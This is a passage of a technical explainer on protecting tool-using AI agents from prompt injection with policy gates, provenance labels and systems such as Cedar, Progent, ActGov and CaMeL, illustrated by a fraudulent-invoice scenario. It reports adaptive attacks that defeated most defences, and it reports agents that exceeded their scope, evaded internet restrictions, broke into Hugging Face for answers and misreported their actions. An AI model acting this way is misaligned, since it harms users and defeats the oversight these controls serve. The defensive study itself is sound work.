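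Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. Automated attacks reached success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten deal with prompt injection, which matters more for tool calls.

| Defence | Approach | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
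| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
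| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a secret dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Fixed and adaptive tests gave very different results. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives tool-using agents ordinary tasks and plants prompt injections in the data they read. Its own attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two defences that rely on prompting. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

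MELON's result also supports Saltzer and Schroeder's older warning that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers not knowing its design. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

These rates should not be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks and models. They also don't estimate how often a single hostile e-mail would succeed. Some attacks received more feedback than an outsider would normally get, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers still see some use for detectors, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

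The study is evidence against relying on a model's resistance to attack, but it is not direct evidence that policy gates work, because none of the twelve defences was a gate with written rules about permitted values. Four of the defences were detectors separate from the acting model, and attackers defeated those too. Using a separate component adds little protection if its verdict still depends on interpreting the attacker's text. This is also the main worry about using a second language model as a judge.

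### Failures without an attacker

A model can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to mislead it. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, via CNA) describes a problem with "scope authorization". In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. These press accounts show that the problem was serious enough to stop a release, but they give no failure rates.

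OpenAI's explanation suggests why training alone may not keep a model within its permissions. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse at staying in scope. A business wants an agent that keeps trying when a website is slow or a file is missing, but such an agent can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Suppose a user asks the accounts assistant to pay all open invoices by Friday, and the vendor register has no account number for one supplier. A persistent assistant might find a number in an old e-mail and use it. The account check would block that payment just as it blocks the fraudulent one.

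A gate lets developers train a model for persistence and enforce its limits in code. But a persistent model may also find any route the gate does not cover. Mint reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Those restrictions were outside the model, and they failed because they were incomplete. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the company resumed training in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet.

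### The case for relying on training

There is a serious case for trusting the model more. Training has lowered failure rates, and a capable model can detect a suspicious request that no rule covers. For example, it might detect that a supplier's writing style has changed or that an invoice covers work the company never ordered. Written rules also block legitimate actions that their authors did not foresee, and each refusal takes up somebody's time. If a model went wrong in only one case in a thousand, a company might reasonably decide that a gate causes more trouble than it prevents.

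Recent figures give this view some support. MetaSecAlign's 2% on AgentDojo was an improvement against known attacks. The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber exceeded the limits of its task in fewer than 1% of tests, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to a task. The test measures whether a model stays within its assignment, which is a different skill from resisting instructions in a hostile document. OpenAI is also concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so the rate in real use could be higher.

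Even an accurate low failure rate is an average over the cases in the test. It is a good guide to accidents if ordinary use resembles the test, but a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their cases and can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of success. At 0.1%, a thousand attempts give about the same chance, and sending a thousand e-mails costs very little. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who sends the same text repeatedly may do worse than the formula suggests, while one who learns from each failure can do much better.

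A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. More trials reduce this uncertainty, but only for attacks like those in the test. Anderson wrote in 1972 that when "tiger teams", the specialists who tried to break into military computers, failed to get in, the security of the system remained unknown. Nasr and colleagues likewise conclude that no amount of testing can prove a defence robust.

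The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how much harm one failure can do. A 1% rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to read, but hardly for one that makes irreversible payments. Training and gates also guard against different errors. The account check cannot detect that the assistant has picked the wrong invoice, so the company still benefits from a model trained to avoid such mistakes. If the model is misled, the check limits where the money can go.

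OpenAI's products combine training with controls outside the model. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) lists training against prompt injection alongside configurable network access and a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a user's apps, with "a separate check" before they act.

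### What "outside" requires

A gate is outside the model, wherever it runs, if the model has no way to change the gate's decision. Saltzer and Schroeder show how to test for this by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's current rights, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on.

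For the accounts assistant, the question is whether it has any way to pay the account ending in 99. The gate refuses that payment as long as the vendor register lists the account ending in 11. But if the assistant also has a tool for updating supplier records, the fraudulent e-mail could lead it to change the register and then make the payment, which the account check would permit. The company therefore has to control changes to the register as strictly as it controls payments. It also has to control changes to the rules themselves. A coding agent that can edit every file in a project can edit a policy file stored there, so the policy file should be stored where the agent cannot write.

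The model must not hold the credentials. If the payment key is in the prompt, or in a file the agent can read, the agent could use any tool that sends web requests to make a payment without a permission check. The enforcement point should keep the key and attach it to a call only after the policy engine permits that call. OWASP adds that the credential should belong to the specific user and carry the fewest privileges the task needs. An agent working for a clerk with a 1,000-euro limit would then use a credential with that limit, and the payment service could refuse a payment of 2,400 euros even if the gate had failed.

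Human approval also has to be recorded outside the model. The gate has to read it from the system where the person answered, because the model fills in any "approved" field in the call. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of arrangement to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys to open. If different people or programs hold the keys, deceiving one of them is not enough to open the box.

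The log should come from the enforcement point for a similar reason. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done, so a model's report is weak evidence of its actions. David C also expects that attackers will usually need several attempts to refine their text, so a log of refused calls may reveal them before an attack succeeds.

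## How do allow-lists and policy rules decide a call?

The two-line account check stops the fraudulent invoice payment, but a company also needs rules that set which tools the assistant may use, whom it may pay, how much it may pay without asking, and what happens to a call that no other rule covers. A policy engine combines these rules by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the rules and the facts of a call can work out the decision by hand.

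### One decision, step by step

When the model proposes a call, the enforcement point holds it and sends a request to the policy engine. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request has four parts: principal, action, resource and context. In the invoice example, the principal is the company, which the engine identifies by the assistant's credentials. The action is pay_invoice and the resource is supplier V-101. The context contains the other arguments, including the amount of 2,400 euros and the account ending in 99. The engine can also use stored facts about the supplier, such as the account in the vendor register.

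Each rule permits or forbids some set of calls. The engine tests the rules against the request and combines the results:

1. If any forbid rule applies, the answer is deny.
2. If no forbid rule applies and at least one permit rule does, the answer is permit.
3. If no rule applies, the answer is deny.

The last line is default deny, so the company only has to list what the agent needs, and a newly installed tool stays unusable until someone permits it. If the company listed forbidden calls instead, the new tool would be usable until someone forbade it. Because forbid rules take priority, the company can set limits that no later permit rule can override. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this for an emergency stop, an unconditional forbid rule that blocks every tool call at once.

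A rule can also fail during evaluation, for example because it refers to a supplier attribute that doesn't exist. Cedar then skips the rule and reports the error alongside the decision. Its designers considered denying every request on which a rule fails, but then adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones could block everything. However, if the skipped rule is a forbid rule, a permit rule may let the call through. Developers who want the gate to fail closed have to make the enforcement point read the error report and refuse the call.

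Cedar returns only permit or deny, so asking a person for approval takes an extra step. The enforcement point could get the approval and resend the request with a record of it in the context. A separate rule would then permit larger payments only if that record is present. Other systems include approval as a possible decision. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that can allow a call, deny it, require approval or escalate it. A rule that requires approval takes priority over one that allows the call.

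### From a list of tools to a list for one task

An allow-list can be more or less precise, and only some versions would stop the fraudulent payment.

| What the list restricts | Example | Stops the payment to the account ending in 99? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant may call pay_invoice but not delete_vendor | No |
| Argument values | The supplier must be V-101, V-102 or V-103 | No, because the e-mail names a real supplier |
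| Amounts | At most 5,000 euros per payment | No, because the invoice is for 2,400 euros |
| Destinations | Only the account in the vendor register | Yes |
| One task | Only invoice INV-004512, to the supplier's registered account | Yes, and it blocks all other payments too |

Tests with agents also show the weakness of a plain list of tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, which has rules about tool arguments, with a filter that asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. With the filter, agents did less useful work and more attacks succeeded. The filter could only remove a tool or leave it fully open.

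An allow-list written for a single task is the most precise kind, because the same call can be right in one task and harmful in another. Sending an e-mail is legitimate if the user has asked the agent to send Alice an update. If the user has only asked for a summary of unread e-mails, an attacker could use the same tool to steal their contents. A permanent list has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it permits many calls that a given task doesn't need. Single-task lists are harder to maintain, because a person or program has to write a new one for each task.

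### The rules for the accounts assistant

The company's permanent rules for payments could look like this:

```
permit pay_invoice
    if vendor_id is in the register
    and account equals the registered account of vendor_id
    and amount <= 5000

ask a person about pay_invoice
    if vendor_id is in the register
    and account equals the registered account of vendor_id
    and amount > 5000

forbid pay_invoice
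    if the register marks vendor_id as blocked

otherwise deny
```

The call from the fraudulent e-mail names supplier V-101, an amount of 2,400 euros and an account ending in 99. The supplier is in the register and the amount is below the limit, but the registered account ends in 11, so neither the permit rule nor the approval rule applies. No forbid rule applies either, so the engine denies the call by default.

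The same payment goes through if the account ends in 11. A payment of 7,200 euros to that account goes to a person for review, and one of 12,000 euros never reaches the policy gate because the schema's maximum is 10,000. If the company has blocked V-101 over a dispute, the engine denies even the correct payment of 2,400 euros, since the forbid rule overrides the permit. If the company has removed V-103 from the register but not from the schema's list of suppliers, the schema gate accepts a call to pay V-103, but the policy gate denies it because of the register check.

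The account condition could instead be a forbid rule, such as "forbid pay_invoice if the account differs from the registered one", but this would change what happens on an error. If the register has no account for a supplier, the comparison causes an error, and an engine that skips failed rules would then permit any payment up to 5,000 euros to that supplier. When the comparison is part of the permit rule, the engine skips that rule instead and denies the call.

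Under these rules, an honest supplier that has changed banks will not be paid until someone at the company has confirmed the new account and updated the register. The rules also apply to each call separately, so they do not stop ten payments of 4,900 euros.

### Cedar, Rego and what a solver can prove

Developers can write such rules in an ordinary programming language, but a dedicated policy language makes them easier to read and check. In Cedar, the permit rule for payments could look like this, with the amount in cents:

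```
permit (
  principal == Client::"accounts-assistant",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource is Vendor
)
when {
  resource has account &&
  resource.account == context.account &&
  context.amount <= 500000
};
```

The part in round brackets identifies who may do what to which kind of resource, and the part after "when" adds conditions. The line "resource has account" tests whether the register lists an account before the next line uses it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that finds rules without such a test. It also finds misspelled attributes, comparisons between the wrong types, and rules that can never apply. The validator needs a description of the application's principals, actions and resources.

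Cedar leaves out general loops and side effects, so every evaluation ends and the order of the rules doesn't matter. These restrictions also let a program translate the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, which checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the translation is sound, complete and decidable, which means the solver reports only real problems, misses none of the kind it checks for, and always reaches an answer.

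The solver can compare two versions of a rule set by searching for a request that one version permits and the other denies. If it finds one, the developer gets a concrete example of the difference. In a to-do list application described by Cutler and colleagues, a rule was rewritten to stop interns from creating lists, but the solver found that it also stopped an intern called Aaron from seeing his own lists. In their tests, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

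People easily misread changes of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter but permits more, such as a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items. The analysis flags the change as more permissive. It can also find a permit rule with contradictory conditions, a rule that permits everything, or a forbid rule that blocks everything a permit rule allows.

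Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, has its own language, Rego. Rego is based on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. A Rego policy can return structured data as well as yes or no, so "ask a person" can be one of its results. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three example applications. They also write that no earlier authorisation language had an encoding with Cedar's guarantees. The speed difference probably matters little for an agent because the model takes much longer to write a call. Being able to analyse the rules is a better reason to choose Cedar, while Rego may suit a company that needs more varied answers.

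A solver could prove that the payment rules never permit a payment to an unregistered account, but not that the register is correct or that 5,000 euros is a sensible limit. The proofs also depend on Cedar's restrictions. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with rules that can refer to an agent's earlier calls. A rule set that includes such rules can no longer go through this formal analysis, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports.

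### Where to put the check

The same rules give different protection depending on where the enforcement point stands.

| Place | Information available | What gets around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop, the code that passes calls from the model to the tools | The user's request, earlier steps and every proposed call, including calls to built-in tools | Other code in the agent that calls a tool directly, or an agent that can edit its own program |
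| Gateway between agents and tools | The tool, its arguments and the caller's identity, for all agents that use the gateway | Built-in tools and any connection that avoids the gateway |
| Tool server | The arguments and the tool's own data | Another tool or program that reaches the same service |
| Downstream service, such as the payment system | The credential, the requested operation and the service's records | A credential with more rights than the task needs |

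A demonstration on HackerNoon adds a permission check to the loop of OpenClaw, an agent framework. Before any tool runs, the modified loop sends the proposed call to a Cedar policy engine. If the engine denies the call, the agent receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what the rules would allow. The demonstration shows that this works technically, but it uses deliberately simple rules and doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

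Shi and colleagues offer Progent in two forms. Developers can build it into the agent with a few lines of code, so that it also covers built-in tools. Users who can't change the agent can instead send its traffic through a separate proxy program, but the proxy misses any built-in tool that doesn't use the external connection. In a coding agent, that could include the command line.

AWS argues for a gateway because checks inside many separate tools are hard to audit and keep consistent. With a gateway, a company can change its payment limit by editing one rule instead of the code of several tools. The gateway also has to pass on the user's identity so that the downstream service can run its own checks. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that otherwise every call runs with the agent's permissions.

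### AWS AgentCore as a deployed case

AWS sells a gateway of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. The policy component, Policy in AgentCore, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AgentCore Gateway, the enforcement point, receives tool calls over the Model Context Protocol, and Policy in AgentCore checks them against the company's rules before the gateway forwards them. Companies can write rules in Cedar or in Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar rule unchanged, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

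The rules can combine facts from two sources. In AWS's discount example, a customer must have platinum status and order at least 50 items. The status comes from the signed token the user receives at login, which the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the model's call. The model could therefore meet the quantity condition with a false number, but it couldn't give an ordinary customer platinum status.

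The gateway also uses the rules before the model proposes a call. When an agent asks for the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out those that the current rules would always deny. AWS presents this as a way to eliminate attempts to use them. Hostile text could still give the model the name of a hidden tool, so the gateway still needs to check each call.

AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY mode, in which the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing. The recorded decisions are compared with the expected ones before enforcement is switched on. For tools that write to databases, send e-mail or move money, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses until a person responds, with a procedure for when nobody does.

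Several configuration errors are soon obvious because they lead to refusals. A policy engine with no rules denies everything. If the gateway's own account lacks the rights to consult the engine, all tool calls fail even where permit rules exist, as AWS documents. A company is less likely to notice that it has left the gateway in LOG_ONLY mode, or that an agent has a second route to a tool, because the agent then works normally. AWS's documentation explains how the product works, but it isn't an independent test of how well customers' rules stop attacks.

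### Who writes the rules?

People can write the permanent rules by hand. This is probably best for a handful of payment rules, since the finance department can read them and take responsibility for them, but it becomes difficult when an agent has hundreds of tools or needs a new list for each task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent independently, points out that a deterministic guarantee is only as good as the rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

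AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The validator then checks that the tools and arguments exist, and the solver looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. AWS writes that this feedback makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figure. Neither check would catch a limit of 50,000 euros where the administrator wanted 5,000, so a person still has to read the translated rule.

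#### Progent

In Progent, a language model writes an allow-list for each task. It writes the first version using only the user's request and the available tools, before any hostile text can reach it. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers information, and an SMT solver compares the old and new versions.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P permits, and let A(P′) be the set that the proposed policy P′ permits. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the proposed policy permits no new calls, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion, which requires approval.

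Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that e-mail. Alice's e-mail asks for a summary of recent e-mails to be sent on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy-writing model proposes three more tools, which is an expansion. When the agent finds the right Slack account, the model restricts messages to that recipient, and this restriction takes effect at once. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If that text misleads the model into adding the e-mail tool, the solver flags another expansion. The solver can't determine that Alice's request is legitimate and the stranger's is not, so whoever approves expansions has to make that judgement.

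Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The tests automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. The low attack rates therefore didn't depend on a careful user, but the solver's check also blocked nothing, so the 1.0% mainly measures how well the model wrote the lists.

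Other settings on AgentDojo help separate these effects. When the first list stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded under human review, but the study assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so that reviewer would have a fairly light workload.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the attack success rate to zero. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which Progent isn't designed to stop. They also tried three adaptive attacks, including an automated search, and these raised the success rate only slightly. This is encouraging, but Progent has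 not yet been tested as Nasr and colleagues tested twelve other defences, using much more varied methods and human competitors.

The outside review also warns that hostile tool results may loosen the rules during an update. Progent's current version prevents this from happening silently, but it can still happen if someone approves the change.

#### ActGov

ActGov prepares its rules before the agent starts work. A language model drafts them from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks that succeeded. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call instead of raw text. These facts include whether the call sends data outside the company, whether the task covers the tool, and what kind of source an argument came from.

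Because each fact has a limited number of possible values, the solver can search all combinations. For each safety requirement, it looks for a combination that the rules permit but the requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and the solver checks them again. When no such combination remains, administrators review the rules and freeze them. During a task, ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model still supplies some of the facts. If that model wrongly labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the rules may permit the payment even though the proof is correct.

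Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in which agents must also follow legitimate instructions from third parties. They used half of the attack cases to prepare the rules and half for testing. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review. The results below use DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, and "tasks" means ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

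| Rules | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, prepared on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, prepared on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov stopped almost all the attacks. On AgentDyn, its rules prevented about eight successful attacks per hundred attempts, but also caused about seventeen ordinary tasks per hundred to fail. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack could do. Losing those tasks is easy to justify for bank transfers but hard to justify for restaurant suggestions.

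The comparison with Progent is less clear than it looks. ActGov's rules were adjusted to the benchmark's tools and tasks over ten rounds, whereas Progent wrote new lists for each request. Progent completed more tasks than ActGov on AgentDojo with this model, but fewer with the other three models tested. Its poor result on AgentDyn shows how hard it is to predict what a task will need when this emerges during the task.

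Human review and a strong drafting model seem to affect how many tasks the agent completes more than they affect security. In a smaller test on AgentDyn without human review, rules drafted by three models kept successful attacks at or below 0.7%. The agent completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks with the best of these rule sets and 28.3% with the worst.

### When a rule is missing

Under default deny, a missing permit rule stops useful work. In the last row of the table, where the rules had been prepared for other tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only one in ten of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks. A security test that counted only attacks would have missed this problem.

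The accounts assistant could run into this as soon as the company gives it a tool for recording credit notes. If nobody has written a rule for the tool, the engine denies every call to it. A clear refusal message at least lets the agent finish the rest of its work and tell the user what is missing. Progent's standard message contains the reason for the refusal and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. The company could also send unfamiliar calls to a person instead of denying them, but it would need someone with the time to examine them properly.

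Frequent refusals pressure administrators to write broad permits. "Permit all accounting tools" would quickly solve the credit-note problem, but it would also allow calls to any other accounting tool the company has connected, such as one for editing supplier records. A safer change permits only the new tool and limits its arguments. Before installing the change, the administrator can use the solver to confirm that the old and new rules treat pay_invoice the same way. Administrators also need to remove permissions when the work that required them ends, which is why AWS recommends a review every three months.

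## How is permission tied to where a request or value came from?

The payment rules reject the account ending in 99 because the vendor register lists a different one. Many arguments have no such register to check against, such as a new client's e-mail address or the path of a file that the agent first has to find. A policy gate can instead use provenance, the record of which source supplied or influenced a value. It can permit an e-mail address that the user typed and refuse one that appeared only in a stranger's message.

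Three kinds of origin matter, and each needs its own check: the person whose authority a call uses, the text or record each argument came from, and, for an agent that works in a web browser, the websites it reads and acts on, which browser engineers call origins. The check on arguments does the most to stop the fraudulent payment, but it is also the hardest to build because a language model combines text from all its sources before it writes a call.

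### The user's identity, from login to database

In August 2026, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gave a worked example of the check on authority. Sales and finance staff use the same chat agent, but sales may see only contracts and finance only invoices. If the agent had its own account with access to everything, its code would have to filter the results for each user, and hostile text or a bug could defeat the filter. In AWS's design, the user's identity travels with the request:

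1. The employee logs in, and the login service issues signed tokens that contain the employee's department.
2. The platform that hosts the agent checks the signature, the expiry time and the department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. When the agent needs a record, it sends a token to AWS's credential service, which checks it again and returns temporary credentials marked with the department. In the example they last 15 minutes.
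4. The agent queries the database with these credentials, and AWS's access rules refuse any query outside that department's part of the table.

The agent can't change the department, because the credential service reads it from the signed token. The agent's own role has no access to the database, so a misled agent has no broader credential to fall back on. If administrators forget to grant the permission that lets the department pass into the credentials, which is a likely mistake, the database refuses the queries.

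Salesforce, an outside service that holds customer records, doesn't use AWS's access rules. AWS's identity service therefore exchanges the user's token for a Salesforce token tied to the same user, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules. The protection is weaker for searches of internal documents, because the agent's code adds the department filter and AWS's access rules can't check it. AWS suggests that companies needing stricter isolation keep a separate document collection for each department.

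Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* quotes AWS's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". The claim is reasonable for the database and for Salesforce, but the boundaries only separate one user's access from another's. If the finance director has asked the accounts assistant to process invoices, a payment to the account ending in 99 uses the director's own authority and stays within the director's limit, so the boundaries would not block it.

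### Which websites an agent may read or act on

Browsers prevent a page on one site from reading a user's data on another. An agent can undo this protection because it works across many sites where the user is logged in. A hostile page could lead the agent to copy a private message from the user's webmail into a form on another site.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of read-only origins, which are sites whose content the model may receive, and another of read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable. An advertisement loaded into the recipe page from a site on neither list never reaches the model. A misled agent could still leak what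 it has read, but only to the read-writable sites.

The planning model reads web pages, so it can't be trusted to choose its own lists of sites. It proposes sites, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant to the task. This function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. Before the planning model can visit a site that isn't yet on the lists, a variant of Chrome's critic model checks whether the site is relevant. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes that isn't a known public one, because an agent could otherwise leak a secret by putting it into an address.

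The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set. Parker gives no attack success rates for either version. Lists of sites also cannot distinguish between content on the same site. A hostile product review on the supermarket's page comes from a permitted origin, and the fraudulent e-mail would appear in the company's webmail. To treat parts of a page or mailbox differently, the software has to label the data itself.

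### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an established method for tying permission to where data came from. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives and passes the label on to everything derived from that data. A label can record who may see the data (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity).

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply the method to agents. Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced each one. A few rules then spread the labels through the graph. In simplified form:

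```
tainted(x)   if x is untrusted input
tainted(x)   if x depends on some y, and tainted(y)

secret(x)    if x is sensitive input
secret(x)    if x depends on some y, and secret(y)

deny(x)      if x sends data outside the company,
             and tainted(x), and secret(x)
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and then tries to send an e-mail. The e-mail depends on both the document and the file, so it has the labels of both, and FORGE blocks it. The same e-mail would go through if it depended only on public text. FORGE doesn't need to recognise the hostile instruction, because the rule concerns the combination of sources and destination.

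The rule wouldn't stop the fraudulent payment, because that payment discloses no secret. Blocking every payment influenced by an outsider's text would also block genuine invoices. The company needs a label for each argument, so that it can let the e-mail supply the invoice number but not the account. Labeling is difficult because any part of a model's input may influence any token it writes, so nobody can tell from the finished call which text led to the digits 99. Designers either keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the calls or check each finished value against texts from accepted sources.

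### A plan that the e-mail cannot change

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as using two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program step by step and tracks the source of every value.

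Suppose the user asks the accounts assistant to pay V-101's invoice INV-004512 for 2,400 euros, using the bank details in the supplier's e-mail. The privileged model could write:

```
mail    = find_email("INV-004512")
account = ask_quarantined_model(mail, "Which account do they give?")
pay_invoice("INV-004512", "V-101", 2400, account)
```

The first three arguments of the payment come from the user's request. The account number comes from the e-mail, and the interpreter labels it with that source. Before running pay_invoice, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy and refuses the call if the policy accepts account numbers only from the user or the vendor register. The e-mail might also contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may repeat this instruction but can't act on it, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

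*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests confirm the security, but agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 models with public weights, 13 of them small. Without any attack, agents completed 24.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% with no defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested models from commercial providers on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The attack figures below are for fixed attack texts.

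| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

Part of the loss comes from failures to produce a program that can run. On eight of the 15 models Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of episodes ended without one. On one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, the figure was 68% because the model returned no code. Attempts to repair the programs also use many tokens. CaMeL used about 94,000 per episode, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent.

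Writing the plan in advance also works badly for some tasks. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROPE* that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where agents often have to choose the next step based on what they have just read. None of these tests used a leading model of 2026. Such a model might write better programs, but it still could not plan for requests in an e-mail it had not yet read.

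### Taking every important value from the request

In CaMeL, the agent's own model writes the program that runs, and in Progent it writes the allow-list. Xu and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes in an allow-list let attacks through, while its mistakes in a program make tasks fail. In their system, CapLite, the model proposes calls and ordinary code decides which are permitted.

The code first sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. "Get", "search" and "list" indicate a tool that only reads, while "send", "create" and "pay" indicate one that writes, meaning that it changes something. CapLite refuses to use a tool that it can't classify. It then treats each argument of a writing tool as authority-bearing unless the schema shows that the argument is free text, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed list. A task goes through four steps:

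1. **Planner.** The model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It proposes up to ten calls, and each argument is either a copy from the request or a placeholder. CapLite now commits the writing calls, so that no later step can add, remove or reorder one.
2. **Reader.** The model looks up information in a loop of up to ten read-only calls, and it can adapt each lookup to what it has found. It may open a web address only if the address is in the request, because opening an attacker's address could itself leak data.
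3. **Filling in.** Code extracts possible values for each placeholder from the results, and the model picks one. For authority-bearing arguments, the code offers only values that also occur in the request. The model writes free text, such as the body of a message, in its own words.
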